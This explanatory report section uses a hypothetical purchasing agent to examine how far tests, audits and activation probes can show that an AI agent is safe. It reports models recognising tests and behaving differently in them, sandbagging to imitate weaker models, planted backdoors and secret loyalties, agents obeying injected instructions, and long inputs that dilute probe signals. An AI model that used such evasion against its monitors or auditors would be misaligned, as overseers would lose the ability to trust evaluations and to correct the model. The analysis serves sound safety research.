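Volkswagen's engineers built a system much like Srivastava's unsafe one. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the full emissions controls during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception and later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

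The trigger here was ordinary driving, so ε was close to 0 and δ close to 1. A regulator who repeated the laboratory test a million times would have recorded only passes.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2014 by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on public roads. Observation from outside succeeded here, since they needed no access to the software. But they had two advantages that the purchasing agent's owner may lack: they knew which gases to measure and what the legal limits were, and the cars exceeded those limits on almost every drive. Their measurements didn't explain the excess. Volkswagen admitted that the cause was deliberate only after more than a year of questions from regulators.

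### How well language models recognise tests

Language models can learn during training to recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it in 12 models. Each model was shown 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five closed questions about where each transcript came from. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

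Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. Developers have since released more capable models, so these figures may be too low for current ones. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which reported up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools.

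These scores translate roughly into Srivastava's trigger rates. Suppose that, in real use, an unsafe agent misbehaves only in the 5% of sessions that look least like tests, and that the scores for tests and real use follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows how often the agent would misbehave in tests if it applied the same cutoff there.

| AUROC | Share of tests in which the agent misbehaves | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it once |
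|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.41% | 730 |
| 0.89 | 0.036% | 8,300 |
| 0.95 | 0.0036% | 84,000 |

The earlier example, with ε at 0.00001, would need an AUROC of almost 0.97, which is slightly above the highest of these measurements. An agent with the best score in *EvalDetectBench* would have a good chance of getting through a few thousand tests without misbehaving.

The translation gives only a sense of scale. In the experiment, a model reads a finished transcript and answers a direct question about it, while a working agent sees only what has happened so far and nobody asks it the question. Some of the apparent skill may also come from irrelevant clues. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and that models generally judged Claude's transcripts to look more like real use. The researchers only partly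 adjusted for this.

Evidence also comes from models that bring up testing unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported that the model mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. They also report that the evaluator Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier research which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often identify the exact purpose of a test of its alignment.

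A monitor that searches for remarks about being tested will miss some cases where a model is aware of the test. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware of them. A model that does write out its reasoning may also use the fact that it is being tested without stating it.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including some by Anthropic, in which researchers strengthened or suppressed a model's internal signals of test awareness and its behaviour on safety tests changed. Real use can be more dangerous than the tests suggest if the model behaves well because it recognises a test, or less dangerous if it behaves badly because it believes its actions have no real consequences. Claude Mythos 5 wrote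 that it was in a simulation when it published its malicious package. A purchasing agent that mistook a real payment for a test could spend money carelessly.

### Showing that a model can't do something

Showing that the agent can't tell tests from real use would help the owner. Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, also a single-author preprint, that behaviour alone can never show this. He applies the argument to any distinction a model might draw.

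Mahran describes a model by grouping the inputs it can't tell apart. If two invoices are in the same group, the model must give both the same reply. He describes the evaluator in the same way, because it can only grade differences it can detect.

If a model cannot distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, and the inputs need different replies, an evaluator who tries both will see the model give the same reply twice and fail at least once. But a model that can distinguish everything the evaluator can, and more, can ignore the extra differences and answer exactly as a model that cannot detect them would. A test can therefore show that a model draws a distinction but not that it lacks one, which is Mahran's one-sided bound.

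Mahran's worked example uses 20 solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge reads only the final answer, so it can distinguish ten groups. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge sends each solution to a model and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that solution.

- Model B reads both the reasoning and the answer, but always replies with a valid solution that has the same answer.
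- Model B′ reads only the answer and gives exactly the same replies as B.
- Model D reads only the answer and mistakes an 8 for a 3.

B and B′ pass all 20 tests, and their replies don't reveal that B can also read the reasoning. D fails on either the 3s or the 8s. If the judge treated failure as a sign that a model was hiding an ability, it would wrongly flag D and miss the ability that B is hiding.

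Adding a second judge that reads the reasoning helps if B cooperates, because B can then show that it reads the reasoning too. But if B keeps copying the weaker model B′, it fails on the flawed solutions exactly as B′ does, and no judge of its behaviour can distinguish perfect imitation from real weakness.

Mahran notes several limits to the theory. It assumes a model that keeps no memory between tests and whose groups have sharp boundaries. It shows that a suitable imitation exists, but not that a model could work one out or would try to. Even showing the distinctions a model does draw can take an impractical number of tests, because the evaluator has to try every relevant input. Drawing a distinction also doesn't prove an ability, since a program that copies its input passes the echo test without understanding anything.

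For the purchasing agent, the bound matters most when a safety claim depends on something the agent can't do. If the agent pays against genuine authorisations and refuses forged ones, its owner learns that it can tell them apart. If it pays against both, it may be unable to spot a forgery, or it may spot the forgery and pay anyway. Similarly, if the agent behaves differently in tests and in real use, that could show that it recognises the tests, but it could also recognise them and behave the same way in both.

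### Triggers that someone plants

An attacker may also deliberately install a trigger, known as a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient examination can detect.

This doesn't apply to every way of planting a backdoor. Many attackers poison the training data, adding examples that teach a model to give a certain response whenever a trigger appears. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), another single-author preprint, considers cases where the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. It shows that if the attacker's training procedure can learn the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can recover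 it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together with keys that were easy to recover, but neither did better than chance with a kind that mathematicians consider hard to recover.

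The result does limit attackers, but it gives a monitor's owner little protection before a backdoor causes harm. It doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights or manipulate the randomness used in training. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko accepts that even full access to a model doesn't supply them. The purchasing agent's owner may have none until the backdoor has cost the company money. A good log becomes useful then, because it preserves the inputs that preceded each harmful payment.

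### Whether worst cases matter

An engineer might object that these proofs have little bearing on the systems people are likely to build. Srivastava chose his unsafe systems to defeat the evaluator, and Pérez-Acle's difficult programs were contrived too. Srivastava acknowledges that typical trained models may have no hidden trigger, and a developer would have no reason to train a purchasing agent to count to 200,000 and then break the rules.

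Models that try to hide something also tend to do it imperfectly. Mahran recounts an experiment by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel in which models deliberately underperformed on tests while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2–6% when the models had not been told about it and 16–36% when they had, so it caught most of them in both cases.

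The objection is a good reason not to assume that every clean record hides a dangerous system. But it concerns how likely such systems are before testing, and a modest number of clean tests barely changes that likelihood. If the owner initially believes there is a 10% chance that the agent has the trigger from the earlier example, the chance is still 9.1% after 10,000 clean tests. An owner who started at 0.1% would end at 0.09%.

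The confident owner may well be right, but their confidence came from beliefs about how developers train models, or from experience with similar ones, rather than from the tests. A safety claim should state those beliefs so that others can challenge them. Tests become persuasive once there are enough of them. After 300,000 clean ones, the first owner's 10% would fall to about 0.6%, provided the tests contain the trigger at the assumed rate.

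Hidden differences between tests and use may also be more likely in language models than in ordinary invoice software. Developers tend to correct the bad behaviour that their tests reveal, which can leave bad behaviour that appears only outside the tests. A model that recognises tests also has the information it needs to behave differently in them, whether or not anyone intended it to. This isn't evidence that a particular agent is unsafe, but it does mean that an owner can't dismiss the possibility merely by calling it a worst case. Audits of models with planted faults measure more directly how well examiners find such problems.

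### What changes in real use

Live monitoring avoids much of Srivastava's problem because it covers the sessions in which the trigger is common, and he lists it among the safeguards that his results call for. If a trigger appears in 5% of real sessions and the monitor recognises every failure, 59 sessions give a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, compared with the 300,000 tests needed before release. The purchasing agent handles 59 sessions in under 15 minutes.

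However, the monitor finds the trigger only when the failure happens. Those 59 sessions would contain about three harmful ones. The company could absorb three unauthorised payments of $12,000, but not payments that emptied its account.

The advantage also depends on recognising the failure. If the monitor's sensitivity to it is only 1%, it takes about 6,000 sessions to reach a 95% chance of a flag, by which time the agent will have failed about 300 times. Some failures may never raise a flag. For example, an agent that paid slightly inflated invoices from a dishonest supplier might produce a record that looks like normal business. Mahran's limit therefore applies to live monitoring as much as to tests, because both depend on detecting a difference.

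Moore's result also applies to a live record, because it is finite too. An agent that changes its behaviour at the end of the financial year will have a clean record until then. A backdoored agent can also have a clean record while the attacker saves the trigger for a large payment, so its owner can't conclude from months without an attack that there is no backdoor.

The owner can narrow the gap further by making tests hard to recognise. The company already plants violations in ordinary traffic to measure its monitor, and these can also test the agent if they arrive through the usual suppliers' addresses, at the usual times and in the usual format. The owner can then compare how the agent handles the same forged authorisation in ordinary traffic and in a formal test. If it refuses 99% of forgeries in formal tests but only 90% in ordinary traffic, the owner knows that the formal tests overstated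 its safety, even without knowing what the trigger is.

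## Choosing what access to add beyond behaviour

Comparing formal tests with ordinary traffic can show the purchasing agent's owner that the tests overstated the agent's safety, but not why. The owner may also wonder whether the agent was able to recognise a forged document that it relied on when it paid, or whether its log is accurate. More sessions of the same kind won't answer these questions, so the owner has to decide what else to ask for and from whom. The bank has some of the useful evidence, and some is inside a model that belongs to another company.

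### What the two sides dispute

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit can't be rigorous if the auditor may only send queries and read the replies. A system has too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss backdoors and other unusual failures. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. If the purchasing agent refuses a forged authorisation, the refusal might come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers without fixing the fault behind them.

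Cen and Alur start from the constraints on auditors, including trade secrets, privacy law and small budgets. They want query access to be the minimum for every audit, because it produces evidence that an auditor can definitely attribute to the system. It also lets auditors use the same audit on products with very different internals. They think full access to how a developer built a model is often unnecessary, since an audit meant for many systems can't be tailored to the details of each one.

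The two papers' positions are closer than their conclusions imply. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, and Cen and Alur accept that query access isn't enough for every purpose. Cen and Alur suggest adding, for example, the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers.

Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit requires more scrutiny, while Cen and Alur would first specify the claim to be tested and the acceptable error rates, then work out what evidence the test needs. Cen and Alur's approach suits a buyer better because it ties each request for access to a claim. But it only works if someone has measured how much each kind of access adds, and most of those measurements are newer than either paper.

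Commercial interests also affect the argument over access. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Evaluators, in turn, have an interest in deeper access because it gives them more work.

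### Records and documents

The least intrusive addition is a record from the agent's surroundings, such as the bank statements that expose false log entries and missing payments. The company can usually get these without the developer's help. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began improving its collection and monitoring of security logs and combined this with stronger barriers between its experiments and the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reports that the whole effort caused great cost and delay, but bank statements would cost a purchasing agent's owner very little.

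These records cover only what happened, so they can't show what the agent would do with a different supplier. A slightly inflated invoice would look normal in them too.

Training data and internal documents can help auditors explain behaviour and decide what to test. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can use them to trace a problem to a dataset or a decision by the developer. Auditors can also check whether the training data contained the test questions. If it did, a good score may show only that the model was trained on the answers.

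Black-box tests can work much better when auditors know what to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models to be secretly loyal to a particular party. Auditors who didn't know the party failed to find the loyalty with black-box methods. One of these methods was Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model, and it gave the altered models much the same scores as unaltered ones. Auditors with access to training files or internal emails might learn the party's name.

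However, a developer with something to hide can leave it out of the documents. Sharing documents can also expose trade secrets and personal data, so developers have legitimate reasons to refuse. Even complete documents only describe how the model was made, and an auditor still has to infer from them what it does.

### Retraining a model to reveal an ability

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. Auditors can use it to look for abilities that a model doesn't show and that they can't rule out from its behaviour alone. The developer can allow this without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on a model but can't copy it.

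*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute that compared this with other methods. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by performing badly on purpose. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless a password appeared. A second team, the auditors, had to work out which models were sandbagging. To confuse them, the first team could also give any of the models odd but harmless habits.

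The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to read the models' internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. Random guessing would probably have been more accurate. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

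| Access | What helped | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Little, although simpler models in a practice round had been easier to catch | The sandbaggers closely imitated a weaker model |
| Internal activity | Probes found signs of deception in one sandbagger across many tests | Harmless odd habits also set off the probes |
| Fine-tuning | One correct example from the test restored every sandbagger's full ability | Some harmless models improved too |

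The first row is a practical case of Mahran's argument that a capable model can imitate a weaker one. Fine-tuning avoids the problem by making the model use the ability, but an improvement doesn't prove the model was hiding anything. If the purchasing agent began to refuse forgeries after training on one example, it might have recognised them all along, or it might have learned to do so from that example.

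This ambiguity may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because fine-tuning removes the underperformance either way. The AI Security Institute's summary of the exercise, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, argues that detection is still important because sandbagging could be a sign of other deception. It also warns that fine-tuning may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where perfect examples are hard to write. Training on related tasks was less reliable because some models sandbagged only on selected tests.

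The exercise used ten models, including those in the practice round, and one team of auditors. That is enough to show how each method can fail, but not how often it would fail elsewhere.

### Reading internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe learns from labelled examples to recognise a pattern in the activations. Other tools are designed to translate them into readable text, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes. Steering means changing the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes.

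The best argument for access to a model's internals is that models don't write down everything they use in their reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. Internal readings suggested that the model recognised a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which it said so. Descriptions produced by Anthropic's method for translating internal states into readable text showed signs of unspoken test awareness 16% of the time.

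There is no ground truth for what a model recognises but does not write down, so it is hard to know how many of these readings are correct. Anthropic's steering experiments give the readings some independent support, because suppressing the signals of test awareness somewhat increased certain kinds of misbehaviour in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume test awareness affects every black-box evaluation. Apollo earns its income from such evaluations and would benefit from the access it recommends, but it also has direct evidence. In a project with OpenAI, it edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

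These large effects show that tests can mislead. But the experiment needed permission to read and edit the model's reasoning, not its activations, so it supports asking for less than the "white-box access" in the title of Apollo's article.

A more basic limit, as Gao (2026) explains in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, is that a model computes its activations from its input. An ideal observer who had the whole input and knew how the model worked could calculate the activations, so reading them would add no information. Real observers can't do this, particularly without the weights, so probes have a practical advantage. A probe may find a warning sign more easily or with fewer resources, but it gives no access to a separate record of the model's intentions.

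### Comparing the tools on planted faults

Researchers can measure what access adds by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its makers had trained it to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. But people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so it is hard to compare many tools this way.

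Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in some copies with example conversations and in others with invented documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in all.

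The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the auditor could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus manual control of the raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
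| Chat, plus a second model to write many raw-text prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best black-box tools beat every internal one by controlling the text that the model received more closely than a chat window allows. For example, the auditor could make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which sometimes revealed what kind of user appeared in its training. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered this and no internal tool helped, but when the model had to write the user's messages, the users it made up were Anthropic employees. With this method, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another.

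Internal tools helped with some models. On models trained with documents and the weaker method of preventing confessions, the tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they made the auditor slightly less successful than it was with chat alone. Steering towards honesty led some models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these.

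The auditor's skill also limited the results. In one case, an internal tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was closely related to the planted cheating. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Newer, more capable auditors might make better use of the same evidence, so the ranking of the tools could change.

The raw-text tools are "black-box" because they don't show the model's internals, but the owner of the purchasing agent may not have access to these tools either. The figure for ordinary chat is closer to what a typical customer could achieve, and a monitor that asks no questions would probably find less.

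*Pando* (2026) compared internal and black-box methods on models that explained their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all, giving both kinds of method the same set of questions and answers. When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were missing or misleading, some internal methods helped, notably one that estimates how strongly each part of the input influenced the decision. The owner of the purchasing agent therefore has most reason to look inside the agent when there is reason to distrust its explanations.

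### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

When researchers plant a fault, they know what there is to find, but the fault may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect theirs may be easier because they added each fault with a small amount of narrow training, which tends to leave a compact, recognisable change inside the model. Faults that develop gradually over long training could be more diffuse.

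Taylor and colleagues give reasons their results could err in either direction. Their sandbagging models were trained directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about when to do it. A model that did reason about it might reveal this in what it writes, or it might adapt when an auditor tried to stop it. Sandbagging that depends on a password may also be unusually easy to remove by fine-tuning.

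In *AuditBench*, the auditor's success depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over all the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour, also says it is unclear whether gains on planted faults carry over to natural ones.

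Searching for natural faults has a different weakness, because nobody knows how many there are to find. The AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* describes a search of its past test transcripts for models reasoning openly about underperforming, which found no examples. The institute thought undetected sandbagging was unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Planted faults are therefore most useful for rejecting tools. A buyer has little reason to rely on a tool that misses simple planted faults, but finding them doesn't show how well the tool will work on an unaltered model.

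### Classifiers that read activity in use

A probe can run on every request, unlike an audit, which happens occasionally. It reuses activations the model has already produced, whereas running a second language model on every request could double the cost of the service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed such probes in its Gemini models.

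A simple probe multiplies each token's activations x by a list of learned weights w, then averages the results over all n tokens:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Long inputs can defeat this design by diluting the signal. Suppose that 50 tokens of a harmful request score 2 each and everything else scores 0. The average is 1 if the request is in a 100-token message, but only 0.01 if it is in a 10,000-token document. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage instead, which handled long inputs better.

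In one study, the best probes performed about as well as full language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system did better still, although the error bars were wide. Its probe decided the clear cases and sent about 8% of requests to a language model. But the new probe designs didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. The probes read users' requests, so they could miss an agent that misbehaves after an innocent request.

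OpenAI uses activation classifiers to monitor its own agents. Its August 2026 system runs them on every token a model produces and passes suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. Most of this probably goes to the investigators, since the classifiers should need little compute. OpenAI's August account doesn't give a detection rate, so outsiders can't yet judge how much the classifiers contribute. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company also included activation classifiers in the safeguards against hacking for its GPT-5.6 models.

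Experiments with other models give reasons for caution. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Taylor first tested probes on small models instructed to sandbag. The probes did consistently well, while a language model that read the outputs did worse as the tasks became harder. The comparison may favour the probes, because the language model had no examples to learn from. Both kinds of monitor became less accurate when the AI Security Institute moved from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one, and from simple questions to a multi-stage coding task. Honest mistakes on harder tasks explained part of the probes' decline, but the probes were also less accurate when the larger model did simple tasks. These were 2025 experiments on two open models, so they don't show whether the decline continues in today's much larger systems.

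A probe can score well on average but still fail when false alarms must be kept low. Gao tested whether a probe could predict when an agent would obey instructions planted in the tool results it read, such as an email telling it to do something its user hadn't asked for. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, meaning it usually gave unsafe attempts higher scores than safe ones. But at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed.

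A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing if few false alarms are allowed. Suppose that out of 100 safe cases, 94 score lower than every unsafe case and six score higher than all of them. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that allows at most five false alarms has to be above all the unsafe scores, so the probe catches no unsafe cases. The AUROC is still high because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms to use.

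Gao labels his own result as insufficiently supported, because he had decided beforehand to require 40 unsafe cases. By the rule of three, zero out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%. He also used a small model, and each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. Repetition makes false alarms much harder to control. If each safe attempt has a 5% chance of an alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in ten is:

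1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Thresholds can also fail on new data. Gao set other thresholds to allow 10% false alarms, but they produced 19% to 20% on the test cases. In two other experiments, monitors that combined activations with visible text did much better, catching 64% and 72% of target cases with thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms. But the monitors detected high-stakes requests in one experiment and predicted refusals in the other, so neither experiment measured whether an agent would cause harm.

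For the purchasing agent, even a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms a month, so a second model would have to check the alarms before a person did.

### Matching the access to the worry

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internal workings of models. They consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural methods miss. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose access by the failure it addresses rather than by how far it reaches into the model.

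| Worry | Most useful addition | Who can provide it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log is false or incomplete | Bank and network records | The company and its suppliers | Harm can look like normal business |
| Someone planted a loyalty or poisoned the training data | Training data and documents | The developer | The developer can omit things |
| The agent hides an ability | Fine-tuning on the task | The developer, or anyone with an open model | Harmless models can improve too |
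| The agent behaves well only because it recognises tests | Raw reasoning, internal readings and steering | The developer, or anyone with an open model | Nobody can fully check the readings |
| The agent misbehaves only with certain users | Many varied prompts, with control of the raw text | The developer, or anyone with an open model | The hardest planted faults still escaped |

The owner should get the bank records first, because they are cheap and don't require anyone to interpret a model. Most of the other additions depend on the developer. A company that finds this unacceptable could build its agent on an open model, which it can fine-tune and probe itself, but it would need people who know how to do so and might have to accept a less capable agent.

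If the company stays with a hosted model, it can ask the developer to test for particular failures and share the results. When a developer says it monitors internal activity, the owner should ask what share of violations its classifier catches at the threshold in use, and how many false alarms it raises per session. Both figures should come from long sessions with payment tools, since a score from short chat messages could be much too optimistic.

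## Deciding whether monitoring justifies deployment

Suppose the developer replies that its classifier catches 95% of the purchasing agent's violations. Reassured, the owner takes on enough suppliers to give the agent six times as much work and stops paying a clerk to look over each week's payments. If the monitor prevents less harm than the owner believes, the company could lose more money than it did before it had a monitor.

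Alamdari and colleagues give this concern one sentence, which contains several causal steps. A company installs a monitor, people overestimate how much harm it prevents, the company expands the system's use or drops other safeguards because of that belief, and total harm rises. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before it.

### How much growth a monitor can support

Let c be the share of harm that the monitor prevents, and k the factor by which use grows because of the monitor. If harm grows in proportion to use, total harm becomes k(1 − c) times its old level. It therefore rises when:

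k(1 − c) > 1

Suppose that before a company had a monitor, its agent committed 20 violations a month that cost the company money. With the monitor in place, the company gives the agent six times as much work, and the agent attempts 120 violations a month. If the monitor stops 95% of them, as the owner believes, six get through, and harm falls to 30% of its old level. If it really stops only 80%, 24 get through, and harm rises to 20% above its old level.

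Harm depends on the fraction the monitor lets through, which rises from 5% to 20% when the fraction it catches, c, falls from 0.95 to 0.8. Rearranging the formula shows that the monitor's benefit disappears when growth reaches a factor of 1/(1 − c).

| Share of harm the monitor really prevents | Growth in use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
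| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

An owner can make this mistake without anyone giving them a false figure. The developer's 95% is a sensitivity, and a violation also has to reach the monitor and somebody has to stop it in time. If 94% of violations reach the monitor, it flags 95% of those, and staff stop 90% of the flagged ones before the money is gone, then, for equally costly violations:

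c = 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80

If the clerk would have caught half of the payments that the monitor missed, dropping the clerk doubles the remaining harm. Threefold growth is then enough to push harm above its old level, since 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2.

The formula is easy to misuse, though. It counts only the growth that the monitor caused. If the owner would have quadrupled the agent's work anyway, harm without the monitor would have reached four times its old level. With the monitor it reached 1.2 times, so the monitor prevented 70% of the harm. The formula also leaves out the benefits of the extra work. An owner might reasonably accept 24 bad payments a month in return for handling six times as many invoices, but the overconfident owner agreed to only six bad payments.

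### Evidence that people overrate monitors

One of the best-measured examples is a model that Epic, a medical records software company, sold to hospitals to check patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases.

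With a sensitivity of 33%, c is at most about a third, and growth of 50% would cancel the benefit. But Wong and colleagues didn't study whether hospitals relaxed their other checks because they had the model, so their results support only the claim that people can adopt a monitor widely even when it protects much less well than advertised.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so these figures don't describe the current product. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the original model, counting only the predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test they order when they already suspect an infection. The AUROC fell to about 0.53, close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from signs that staff already suspected an infection. A monitor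 for the purchasing agent could look good in the same way if most of its alarms came after a supplier had complained.

The people who handle alarms can also become less careful as a monitor improves. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Operators missed failures of an automated system mainly when they had other work to do at the same time. Both experts and beginners missed them, and practice didn't prevent this. People also caught fewer failures when the automation had been steadily reliable than when its reliability varied.

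Frequent false alarms make staff distrust a monitor, as Axelsson argued, but a long quiet period can also lead them to stop looking. The owner therefore can't measure c once and treat it as fixed. However, most of these experiments tested people at simulated controls, so they are better evidence about the person on duty than about the manager who decides to take on more suppliers.

Green (2022) comes closer to that decision in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concludes from research on human judgement that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools that they might otherwise have had to reject. This is the third link of the chain, with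 a human overseer in place of a monitor. Green bases his argument on the policies and on experiments on people, and he doesn't count how many agencies would have rejected a tool without an overseer to point to. He proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the tool, a remedy that carries over well to monitoring.

### A published safety case and its critics

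An AI company that wants to justify a deployment can write a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note their long history in safety-critical industries. A safety case should make overconfidence easier to find, because the company has to write down what it believes about each safeguard, and others can then challenge it.

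Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, judging by its performance on test tasks.

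If both premises hold, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind's case is based on tests rather than a live monitor, but a case built on monitoring would also use observed behaviour as evidence and rely on ordinary human oversight to stop a model that isn't stealthy.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) object to both of its premises. DeepMind had argued that a model would need stealth to cause severe harm, partly because humans under default oversight can't cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed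 faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let a faulty change through without anyone needing to hide it.

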